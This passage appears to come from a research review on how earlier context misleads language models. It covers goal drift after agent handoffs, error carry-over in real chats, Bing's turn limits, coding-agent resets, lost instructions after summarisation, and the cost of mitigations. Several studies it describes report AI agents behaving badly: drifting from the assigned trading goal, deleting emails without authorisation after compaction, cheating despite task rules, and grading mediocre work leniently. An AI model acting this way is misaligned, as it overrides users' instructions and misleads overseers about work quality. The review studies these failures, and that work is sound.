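Bayes' rule separates the cases in principle. A partner instructed to argue for one side will produce arguments whether or not that side is right, so its arguing is not evidence for that side, though a true and relevant fact it mentions may be. An experimenter could test for the difference by having the partner argue for each side in separate sessions. If the model adopts the partner's view both times, it is probably following the partner rather than the arguments.

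### Goals inherited from another agent

In agent systems, one model may take over another's work along with the record of it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the new model follows its instructions when the previous one did not. They used a stock-trading simulation by Arike and colleagues in which a model is instructed in its system prompt to maximise a fund's profits and ignore emissions, while stakeholders send emails urging it to invest in greener companies.

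*Goal drift* is movement away from the assigned goal. Its score is

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in stocks that serve the goal} - \text{money in stocks that do not}}{\text{total budget}}$$

When the model has invested the whole budget, this equals the share of the money in the wrong stocks.

GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gave in to the emails, while the newer models resisted them almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten more steps from the history of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with the profit goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, generally further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

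A model's own history could have the same effect. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. With reasoning, Claude usually noticed the change ("I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!") and sold its high-emission stocks.

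How strictly a model obeyed the system prompt was a poor guide to how much an inherited history would affect it. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the models most affected by an inherited history.

The models that took over also inherited the portfolio, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model inherits $90 million in the wrong stocks and invests a new budget of $10 million correctly. Its drift score is still 0.9 until it sells the old holdings. In a version where the goal changed partway through the simulation, several models bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones. The score therefore reflects both the text's influence on the model and the model's tendency not to undo earlier actions.

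Drift was weaker in a second simulation, where the models ordered a hospital's emergency queue by insurance status under pressure to order it by medical need. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task may explain the difference. The queue also leaves less to undo, since patients leave it and the model can reorder the rest at any step. (Here the "drift" was towards treating the sickest first, a reminder that keeping to an assigned goal is not the same as behaving well.)

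### What this implies for handoffs

Menon and colleagues passed on whole histories and did not test resets or summaries, so any lesson for handoffs is an inference. Their most relevant result is that the correct goal was in the system prompt all along, so restating the goal at the top of a handoff may not be enough if the rest of the text describes months of work towards a different one.

Passing on the state of the work without the reasons behind it should be safer. In the trading example, the handoff would list the holdings, prices and budget, but not the previous model's remarks about its commitment to sustainability, which Qwen3-235B repeated almost as its own policy after taking over. Even a bare list of holdings could act as a cue, because a portfolio full of wind and solar companies suggests that somebody wanted it that way. It might help to tell the model that the holdings may not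 match the goal and that it can sell any of them. Menon and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to reallocate existing investments sharply reduced GPT-5-mini's drift but made little difference to most other models.

It also matters who writes the handoff. A model that has drifted may describe its new goal as the assigned one, just as a handoff that states a biased estimate preserves part of the bias. A program can avoid this risk by copying the original instructions word for word. It would also have to copy later instructions, because users sometimes change their goals. If the fund's managers had really decided in month six to cut emissions, a handoff containing only the first instruction would send the new model back to maximising profit.

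## Evidence from real conversations and deployed agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers designed the conversation and knew which earlier text could mislead the model. Real users change the subject, correct the model and refer back to its earlier replies. Logs of their conversations can show how often a model needs those replies to answer well and how often they make its answers worse. Companies have also described what happened when they cleared the context in their own products, though these accounts are much less rigorous.

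### Replaying real chats with less history

In a study released in February 2026 and later revised, researchers replayed real conversations between people and chatbots. The first version used 300 conversations, all containing a word related to mathematics or programming. The revised version uses 350, of which 200 come from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and 150 from ShareLM, which pools logs from several sources. These conversations have five to ten exchanges each and cover subjects including coding, medicine, finance, homework and fiction.

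The researchers had models reply to each user message in logged conversations and varied how much of the earlier conversation the models saw. They tested three small reasoning models (Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) and GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time. GPT-5 compared each reply with the one the same model wrote from the full history. It judged which was better, or whether they tied, on overall quality (accuracy, completeness and clarity) and separately on staying on topic.

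The table shows for how many of the four models the shortened history did about as well as the full one:

| Earlier text the model saw | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 | 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 | 4 |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The models needed some record of what they had written, because deleting everything caused a substantial loss for every model on both measures. They seldom needed all of it, since the summaries and the last exchange usually worked nearly as well as the full history with about an eighth of the text.

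The researchers' test for "about as well" is lenient, because a pass rules out a large loss but not a moderate one. A shortened history passes if it does better than the full history, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if the two confidence intervals are no more than 10 percentage points apart. Suppose the full history wins 50% of comparisons and the summaries win 36%, each with a margin of error of 2 points. The gap between the intervals runs from 38% to 48%, which is 10 points, so the summaries pass despite winning 14 points less often.

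### How much history a message needs

GPT-5 also sorted the users' later messages by how much they depended on the conversation. It classed 36.4% as new requests that a reader could understand without the history, such as "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film". A single "it" or "the second one" that pointed backwards disqualified a message from this group. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% referred back without giving such feedback ("And does George like it too?"). Since almost two thirds of the messages referred back in some way, the loss from deleting everything is not surprising.

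Many follow-ups still don't need the model's earlier replies. If a user asks for a program and then says "Use Python instead of Java", the model can start again from the original request. GPT-5.2 answered follow-ups better without its earlier replies about 30% of the time, and Qwen3-4B did so about 40% of the time. Overall, the full history still produced better answers to follow-ups. On new requests, the answers were about equally good with or without the earlier replies.

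Besides changing the history, the placeholder condition added an instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message. This could help a model stay on topic, but it could also make the model neglect requirements from earlier messages. The instruction may therefore explain some of the difference between this condition and the full history.

The effect of earlier replies also depends on who wrote them. In the main comparison, the replies came from the log, so another model had usually written them. The researchers then repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history. The small DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B had done better with the logged replies than without them, but they did better without their own. One explanation is that the logged replies, many of them by GPT-4, were better than these two models could write.

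A less interesting explanation is that the users wrote their messages in response to the logged replies. When a user says "the second one is wrong", the model's own earlier reply may have had no second item, or a correct one. The history therefore doesn't quite fit the conversation when the model is given its own replies, but with the logged replies the model isn't relying on its own words. A live experiment, in which users respond to what the model writes, would avoid both problems.

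Limits on reply length may also have made some of these histories worse. Qwen3-4B could write at most 1,024 tokens per reply and GPT-OSS-20B 2,048, including reasoning. According to GPT-5, some of their replies ended mid-sentence or stopped before the answer. Unfinished replies are poor context for the next turn, and a product that let the model finish would probably have fewer of them.

### Errors carried over from earlier replies

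The researchers call it *context pollution* when an error, invented fact or stylistic habit in one reply spreads to later replies. In one conversation, a user asked for a function that splits text into segments and, three turns later, for a different function with a new name and inputs. The model reworked its first function instead of writing the new one when it had the full history, but followed the new request when it had one-sentence summaries instead.

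A WildChat user had a similar problem with GPT-4 while writing a program that evolves a population of ten candidate solutions. He reported that the final population was sometimes only five or seven. GPT-4's first repair reduced it to two, the second produced eight, and the third brought it back to two. The user then asked for a text, including the code, that he could paste into a new conversation to continue the work. This reset with a handoff would remove GPT-4's three failed explanations from the context but carry over the faulty code.

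The cause of some errors is less clear. A user gave GPT-5.2 a link to a paper on the American "Cash for Clunkers" car programme, and the model credited it to the wrong economists. The researchers suggest GPT-5.2 had probably drawn on those economists' work in an earlier reply, when it could not open a link. But the names could also have come from its parameters. The response generated without the earlier replies avoided the error, but only because it named no authors.

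To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check replies from the second turn onwards. They told it to flag only clear harm and to ignore normal continuity, such as a correct reference to earlier work. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%). If errors were independent, a conversation with six replies after the first would have a 60% chance of containing at least one. But errors probably cluster, because an error in one reply can carry over into the next, so the true share of affected conversations is likely to be lower.

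Chen and colleagues report a much higher figure for contextual inertia, more than 70%, but that is a share of wrong answers only, while the 14.3% is a share of all the replies examined.

The rate also depends heavily on Haiku's accuracy. If Haiku wrongly flagged 5% of the sound replies, about a third of the 104 cases would be false alarms. It may also have missed errors, which would make the rate too low.

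The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with filler and had the models answer again. The errors disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This fits the idea that the old replies caused the errors, but a language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so some errors would disappear even with the original history. If half of them would, only 48 of the 96 disappearances would be due to the filler. To measure the filler's effect, an experimenter has to regenerate the same flagged turns with their original history and count how many errors come back.

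Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. With no recurrences in 96 attempts, the recurrence rate with filler is probably below about 3%. If the errors recurred more often than that with the original history, removing the replies made a difference. An error that a model makes repeatedly would recur far more than 3% of the time, but an isolated slip might not.

The retest's result also depends on how it defines success. Haiku's instructions define pollution as harm *from an earlier reply*. Once filler has replaced the earlier replies, no new reply can meet that definition, even if the model makes the same mistake again. If the retest used this definition, it would have found few cases whatever the models wrote. Checking whether the new replies were correct would be a better test. Using filler as long as the original replies would also keep the prompt's length constant, so that any improvement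 would come from removing the original content.

### Reliance on model judges

Language models made most of the judgements in this study. GPT-5 chose between replies and sorted the users' messages, and Haiku looked for carried-over errors. One researcher checked 80 of GPT-5's comparisons by hand and agreed with 92.5% of its verdicts on quality and 93.8% on staying on topic. With only 80 cases, the true rate of agreement on quality could be from about 85% to 97%, and another reader might have agreed less often.

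Random mistakes by a judge make two conditions look more alike, which favours the study's main conclusion. If the full history were actually better in 60% of comparisons and the judge picked the wrong winner 7.5% of the time, the full history would appear to win 58.5%. This distortion is small, but the lenient test for "about as well" adds to it.

GPT-5 might be biased towards writing from its own model family, but this should matter little because both replies in each pair came from the same model. The researchers also randomised which reply came first, so position bias should not consistently favour one condition.

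A judge that reads the whole conversation could over-rely on the earlier replies, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a judge that saw only the user's messages. However, a judge without the earlier replies can't detect when a new reply contradicts them. In another check, GPT-5 saw only the final answers, not the models' reasoning, and the overall pattern was similar.

All of these judgements concern one reply at a time. A reply can be preferred in a comparison and still make the conversation less coherent, for example by renaming a variable that the user has already copied into their program.

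### A filter that chooses for each turn

For GPT-5.2, removing every earlier reply did more harm than good, so the researchers built a filter that decides at each turn. A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) estimates the probability that the judge would prefer the reply written from the full history. The filter keeps the full history when

$$\hat P(\text{judge prefers full history}) \ge \tau$$

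and otherwise replaces the model's earlier replies with placeholders. Raising the threshold τ removes more text. The estimate uses the position in the conversation, the length of the history, the type of message, and numerical summaries of what the message and the history are about.

Several settings kept more than 95% of the full history's performance, and one matched it closely with 70% of the text. The researchers fitted the filter to GPT-5.2's results and then applied it to the other models. "No worse" in the table means that a turn met or exceeded the full-history standard:

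| Model | Turns no worse than with full history (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.5 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.7 | 43.5 |

The first two models had their own replies in the history and the other two had the logged ones.

These percentages understate how often the filter makes a reply worse when it removes something, because they also count turns where it keeps the full history and the reply stays the same. If the filter removed earlier replies on half of GPT-5.2's turns, the 8.4% of turns that got worse would be about 17% of the turns it changed.

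The filter is also not very good at predicting the judge's choice. Its F1 score was 0.61, and none of its individual inputs was statistically significant. Comparing it with a filter that removes the same amount of text by dropping replies at random would show how much its predictions contribute. A simpler rule that removed replies only for new requests did substantially worse than the filter, although the test sample was small.

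The filter either keeps all of the model's earlier replies or removes them all. But when a user writes "the second one is wrong", the model needs one particular reply and perhaps none of the others. The researchers propose keeping only the replies that the current message refers to.

### Microsoft's turn limits on Bing Chat

In 2023, Microsoft imposed frequent resets on the chatbot it had just added to its search engine, Bing, after users posted examples of its strange and hostile replies. In its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repeat itself or give replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone.

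Microsoft gave two causes for Bing's odd chat behavior. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* also quotes the company as saying that the model sometimes reflected the tone of users' questions. The second cause is closer to over-reliance on context, since a user's hostility is not evidence that the answer should be hostile. Confusion about the question might come from the length of the session alone.

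On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited each Bing chat session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context "so the model won't get confused". The reset involved no handoff and applied to every session, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit therefore probably made little difference to most people, but someone working through a longer problem had to explain it again every five turns.

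By 21 February, the limit had risen to six turns a session and 60 a day, according to Comeau's *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (2023). gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* describes a later increase to eight turns a session. Once users reached that limit, Bing refused to answer further questions until they cleared the session.

A five-turn limit prevents any problem that appears only after 15 questions, so it must have stopped some of the failures Microsoft described. But the company's notice included no comparison of replies before and after the change, and no test of whether ten turns would have been as safe. It also does not show that removing misleading text was what helped, because the limit also kept every conversation short.

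### Resets in Anthropic's coding agents

Besides messages, a coding agent's context holds files, program output, and the model's reasoning over hours of work. Anthropic's two 2026 accounts of resets in such systems are best read as case reports, because they describe what engineers saw without isolating its cause.

An Anthropic engineer found context resets essential for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work early as the context filled. The engineer calls this habit "context anxiety" and dropped the resets for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* states that with Opus 4.5 the behaviour was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight".

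A model that finishes early because its context is nearly full is reacting to the amount of text, not relying too much on what the text says. Nothing in the text misleads the model about the task, and the same amount of unrelated text could have the same effect. Rewording the instructions or adding opposing material would leave the context just as full. A reset helps because it makes the context short again, so the success of resets with Sonnet 4.5 is not evidence that they remove anchors or other misleading cues.

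Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also saw Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts near what it treated as the end of its context. According to a second-hand account by fischerafael, *The model that learned to worry*, the model consistently underestimated how much room it had left, and Cognition responded by enabling a version with a million-token context window. If the larger window was enough to fix the problem, the cause was the model's estimate of its remaining room, and the earlier text did not have to be removed. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the new Devin was twice as fast and scored 12% better on the company's own tests, but these figures cover the whole rebuild, not just this change.

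Anthropic's engineer says resets also helped with a second fault, in which models lose coherence on long tasks as the context fills. Over-reliance on earlier mistakes could contribute to this, but so could the length of the context, and he does not separate the two.

Neither Anthropic account includes a controlled comparison of resets, which would require running Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, each with and without resets, and repeating each run several times. The engineer did publish a comparison of two systems using Opus 4.5, but resets played no part in the difference between them. He asked a single agent, and then a system with an added planner and separate evaluator, for a program for making video games. The larger system cost over 20 times as much and produced a game he could play, while the single agent's game did not respond to input.

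He later ran the newer Opus 4.6 on a music-production program. Opus 4.5 had needed the job divided into stages, but the new coding agent worked coherently for over two hours without this. It still left gaps, including a record button that didn't record. We can tell from one run that a long session is possible, but not how often one goes wrong.

The engineer found that agents grading their own work praised it confidently even when it was mediocre. Using a separate agent as the evaluator did not fix this by itself, because that agent was also generous. In early runs it found real problems, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. He had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before he found its grading reasonable. The leniency therefore does not come only from having the earlier work in the context, which fits the small advantage of fresh reviewers in Song's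 experiment. He kept the roles separate because he found it much easier to make an independent evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

### When a coding agent lost its earlier reasoning

On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding assistant, to delete the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. InfoQ (2026) explains that the servers would have had to process the whole conversation again anyway, so shortening it would save time. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn of the session, so the system cleared too much.

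Anthropic reports that this made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 "seem forgetful and repetitive", and that it fixed the bug on 10 April. The bug removed old reasoning, whereas the chat-log study removed old replies, so the two results do not conflict. In a coding session, the reasoning may be the only record of why the model changed a file or rejected another approach. Without it, the model can still see what it did but may try the rejected approach again.

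Users' complaints from this period are hard to interpret because another change overlapped with the bug. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code also used less reasoning by default, and InfoQ notes that users found it less intelligent. Anthropic describes the combined effect of its changes that spring as "broad, inconsistent degradation". It attributes the forgetfulness to the bug but has not said how much the bug alone reduced the quality of Claude Code's work.

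Anthropic's newer system, described in *Scaling Managed Agents*, avoids making such deletions permanent. The company argues that it is hard to know which parts of a conversation later turns will need, so the system stores a complete log of the session outside the model's context. The software around the model can supply a shortened version, and the model can retrieve any stretch of the log, such as the events just before a particular action.

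This arrangement could reset the context while keeping anything the handoff left out available to look up. In the database example, a fresh copy could estimate how long the move would take from the technical details alone, then look up when the old supplier's contract ends. But the log would also contain the email about repainting the office, so a search for anything about schedules could bring the two-week figure back into the context.

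## Costs in coherence, consistency and computing

A reset that removes a misleading number can also remove an instruction the user still expects the model to follow. Randomly rewording prompts can give different answers to two users who asked the same question, and a model that discounts its context will sometimes discount a correct document. Most of these methods also take extra computing and make the user wait longer.

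### Instructions lost in a summary

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that once a summary replaces the earlier context, the model no longer has access to anything the summary omits. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone. To measure the loss, an experimenter has to compare the summary with the original context or observe what the model does next.

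*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that managed an email inbox before and after its context was compacted. The user asked the agent, which ran on GPT-OSS-120B, to suggest emails to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

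The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

For a larger test, the researchers measured the two things separately. *Retention* is the share of instructions still present in the compacted context. *Compliance* is how often the model obeys the instruction when a test question offers one option that obeys it and one that does not. Because a model may pick the right option by chance, they also calculated *effective retention*:

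$$\frac{\text{compliance after compaction} - \text{compliance with no instruction}}{\text{compliance with the instruction restated} - \text{compliance with no instruction}}$$

If a model complies 50% of the time with no instruction, 60% after compaction and 95% with the instruction restated, effective retention is 10/45, or 22%.

The researchers placed 15 instructions, one at a time, in long histories of chats, tool use and web research. The compaction methods they tested retained 17% of the instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini's retention ranged from 6.7% to 98%. The chat histories may exaggerate the problem, because each joined about 128 separate conversations. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired, although it was worded to apply to the rest of the session. But retention was also low, at 28.6% or less, for instructions that were already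 part of real coding tasks.

Longer histories lost more when summarised. On the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and declined as the history grew, while the summaries stayed about the same length and so had to leave out more. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) likewise found in four models that the length of a summary hardly depends on the length of the input or on the prompt.

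### Losses that benchmark scores miss

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on tasks that take hours. In one, an agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it could run but not read. The rules barred it from copying the original, using the internet, or submitting work derived from the original.

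On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The models compacted their context at different rates, so the later summaries came from a different mix of models, which may explain part of the increase. Cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the study does not show that losing the rules caused it.

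Task scores mostly did not reflect the losses from compaction. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published machine-learning research, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they compacted often or rarely, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the most frequent compaction and about 0.60 with less. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover the state of its work by rereading its own files, but not the rules, which exist only in the context.

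Saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not improve PaperBench scores, which stayed about the same for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and fell to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex. A complete log like the one in Anthropic's newer system may therefore be of little use to an agent that can't identify what is missing from its context.

The same study examined 44 real coding sessions, in which 81% of users' instructions were kept in the next summary. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The 81% is much higher than the 17% in the other experiment, partly because over a third of the instructions in these sessions described the product.

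Developers can prevent some of these losses by copying text instead of summarising it. The method in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt and the agent's latest step beside the summary. This would have preserved the three rules, which were in the first message, but not instructions that a user adds later. To keep those too, Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any standing instructions from each user message to a separate list, which they attached to the summary. The list captured over 90% of the instructions in all three kinds of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. A real product would also need a way to remove instructions from the list when the user cancels them.

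Summaries also lose facts. Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026) includes a demonstration for developers in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight long reviews of research on ageing. A 2,783-token summary kept all three main facts on a checklist but none of three figures from the reviews' tables. This was a single run, with a checklist designed to show the contrast. Such losses are still a practical risk, because a user may not know until later which figure she needs.

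### Different answers for different users

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, measured consistency by giving models personality questionnaires with the items in 250 different orders. In another test, they used 100 paraphrases of each item. The models rated each item from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the standard deviation of each item's ratings. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that rates an item 5 in nine runs out of ten and 4 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3.

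Paraphrasing produced significantly more variation than reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the smaller ones. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context could greatly increase variation in small models, so clearing the context may sometimes make answers more consistent.

Prompt randomisation can make consistency better or worse, depending on whether the developer combines answers from several wordings. Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loans, and for one application the model's answer is yes under 70% of possible prompt wordings. With a fixed wording, identical applications get the same answer apart from chance, but that answer depends on an arbitrary choice of words. If the system picks a wording at random for each applicant and uses one answer, two identical applicants receive different decisions with probability 2 × 0.7 ×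 0.3, or 42%.

If the wordings are independent, a majority vote over nine randomly chosen ones would result in a yes 90% of the time, and the chance that two identical applicants receive different decisions falls to 18%. Voting does not help when exactly half of the wordings produce a yes, because identical applicants still receive different decisions half the time.

The lender could also use the same nine wordings for everyone. Identical applicants would then get the same result apart from chance, and no single phrase would decide it. In a chat product, users write their own questions, so two people who ask the same thing in different words may already get different answers. Voting over paraphrases of each question could bring those answers closer together.

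### Benefit lost when the context was right

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) show in *Task Matters* that how much weight a model should give the context depends on the task. They chose questions on which a model had a stable answer of its own and paired each with passages that agreed with that answer or contradicted it. They built several tasks from this material, including copying the relevant sentence from the passage, answering from the passage alone, and ignoring the passage to answer from the model's own knowledge.

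These are the scores of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, in per cent:

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence | 76.7 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| Answer from the passage alone | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| Ignore the passage | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 51.4 |

Contradictions did no harm when the model only had to copy. In the other two tasks, they led the model to give its own answer when it should have followed the passage, and to follow the passage when it should have ignored it. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, had the same problem. When told to ignore the passage, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with it, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points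 lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed.

Adding an explanation to the contradicting passage raised Mistral's score by 13.7 points when the model should have followed the passage and lowered it by 12 points when it should not have. A developer who handles both kinds of request would therefore benefit from such explanations only if the model should follow the passage in more than about 47% of the conflicting requests. A method that makes the model discount its context helps when the model should ignore the passage and hurts when it should follow it. Training a model to disregard cues applies this trade-off to every later request.

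These scores do not measure whether the answers were true, because Sun and colleagues counted the model's original answer as correct when it had to ignore the passage. They also drew the questions from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable.

They also found that a model judge can give too little weight to the reference answer in its prompt. On 50 examples, chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human raters and 0.90 between the humans. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache with motor oil. The model under test repeated this advice, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

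### Adjusting how much a model relies on context

If the right weight varies, a developer might want a control that can turn it up or down. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, built one from two small models, each about a tenth the size of the model they wanted to control. They trained one small model to follow the context and the other to follow its own knowledge. At each step, the large model chooses the next token from

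$$\text{softmax}\left[D_L + \alpha\,(D_P - D_N)\right]$$

Here $D_L$ stands for the large model's scores for the possible tokens, $D_P$ for those of the small model that follows the context, and $D_N$ for those of the other small model. Softmax converts scores into probabilities, and the developer sets α.

In the earlier example of the new chief executive, suppose the large model scores "Jassy" 2 points above "Garman", the name in the context, while the difference between the small models is 3 points higher for "Garman" than for "Jassy". If these are the only two options, the probability of "Garman" is 3% when α is −0.5, 12% when α is 0 and 73% when α is 1.

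On one set of questions with contradicting passages, the method raised Llama-3-70B's score for following the context from 38.1 to 66.7 out of 100, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 42.6 to 89.3. Prompting alone raised the scores to 53.1 and 52.3, respectively. The method can reportedly also reduce reliance on context.

This answers part of the objection, because a developer can use one setting for questions about company documents and another for general knowledge. But somebody still has to know which source deserves more trust. The control also applies to the whole context, so turning it down for the manager's database question would discount the technical details along with the irrelevant email. It requires the large model's scores for every possible token, which some commercial providers do not reveal. The two small models also increase the computing by roughly a fifth.

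### Computing and delay

A worked example can compare the cost of rewording a prompt with the cost of a reset. Providers usually charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. They may also charge less for *cached* text, which the server has recently processed and can reuse if the beginning of the prompt is unchanged. The example assumes that:

- a token of output costs as much as five tokens of ordinary input;
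- a token of cached input costs a tenth as much as one of ordinary input;
- every answer is 500 tokens long;
- new user messages are short enough to leave out.

For rewording, the 2,000-token prompt contains a 200-token question and 1,800 tokens of documents. One call reads the prompt and writes nine versions of the question, and nine more calls answer one version each. A program then counts the votes, which takes negligible computing. For the reset, the conversation has 20,000 tokens, all cached. One call reads it and writes a 1,000-token handoff, and a second call answers from the handoff.

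| What the developer pays for | Calls | Ordinary input | Cached input | Output | Total, in ordinary input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to the 2,000-token prompt | 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Nine paraphrases and their answers | 10 | 20,000 | 0 | 6,300 | 51,500 |
| One more answer in the old conversation | 1 | 0 | 20,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| The reset and the first answer after it | 2 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 10,500 |
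| Each later answer after the reset | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,600 |

The nine paraphrases use about 11 times as much computing as a single answer. If the model rewrote the documents as well as the question, they would use about 29 times as much. Checking that the paraphrases keep the original meaning would add more model calls. If a question recurs, the developer can write the wordings once and reuse them, which reduces the computing to nine times that of a single answer.

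The reset adds 6,000 to the cost of the first answer, including 900 because the handoff is not yet cached. Each later answer costs 1,900 less than it would in the old conversation, so the reset recovers its cost after four more answers. The break-even point is the same if the cache has expired, because the server must then process the 20,000 tokens once at full price with or without a reset. Without any caching, the reset would recover its cost at the next answer.

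If an incomplete handoff forces the model to reread a 10,000-token file, that alone cancels what the reset saves over five answers. In Isabella He's demonstration, the run with compaction took seven turns instead of five, including two searches that the other run did not make. Compaction reduced the reported peak context from 335,279 tokens to 169,164, but the lower figure apparently excludes the call that wrote the summary, a call whose input must have been about 330,000 tokens.

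The user also waits longer. *Slipstream* (2026) describes how an agent pauses until another call finishes writing the summary. At 50 tokens a second, an ordinary answer takes 10 seconds and the handoff adds 20. Writing nine versions of the question takes 36 seconds, and the model can then generate the nine answers in parallel. Each automatic reset, such as ERGO's, adds a rewriting call that can change the meaning of the request.

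### When each method repays its cost

Rewording is worth the extra computing when wording strongly affects the answers, the effects of different wordings are mostly independent, and the decision matters enough to justify ten calls. A developer can check the first condition by trying three or four wordings on a sample of questions. If the answers already agree closely, as they did in the forecasting study, more wordings would only add computing.

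Balancing takes little computing when the developer knows which feature should not matter and can reverse it. Swapping the order of two answers needs only one extra call, and model judges often change their verdicts when the order changes. Balancing a misleading number is harder to justify, since a fresh copy of the model can answer without that context in a single call.

A reset is worthwhile when the suspect material is no longer needed and the handoff can include everything that still is. Sharded tasks meet both conditions, which helps explain the mediator's success, but many real chats do not, because users refer back to earlier replies. In long coding projects, files preserve most of the work, so the main danger is losing rules about how to do it, which the developer should copy word for word. A reset early in a long task is also easier to justify because it can improve more answers,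 whereas a reset just before the last answer is worthwhile only if it improves that answer enough.

Training and adjustable reliance suit products in which one source is nearly always right, such as an assistant that answers only from a company's current policies. A general assistant receives some requests that it should answer from the supplied text and others that it should answer from its own knowledge, and it would have to tell them apart before either method could help. GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% even though its instructions told it to ignore the passage.
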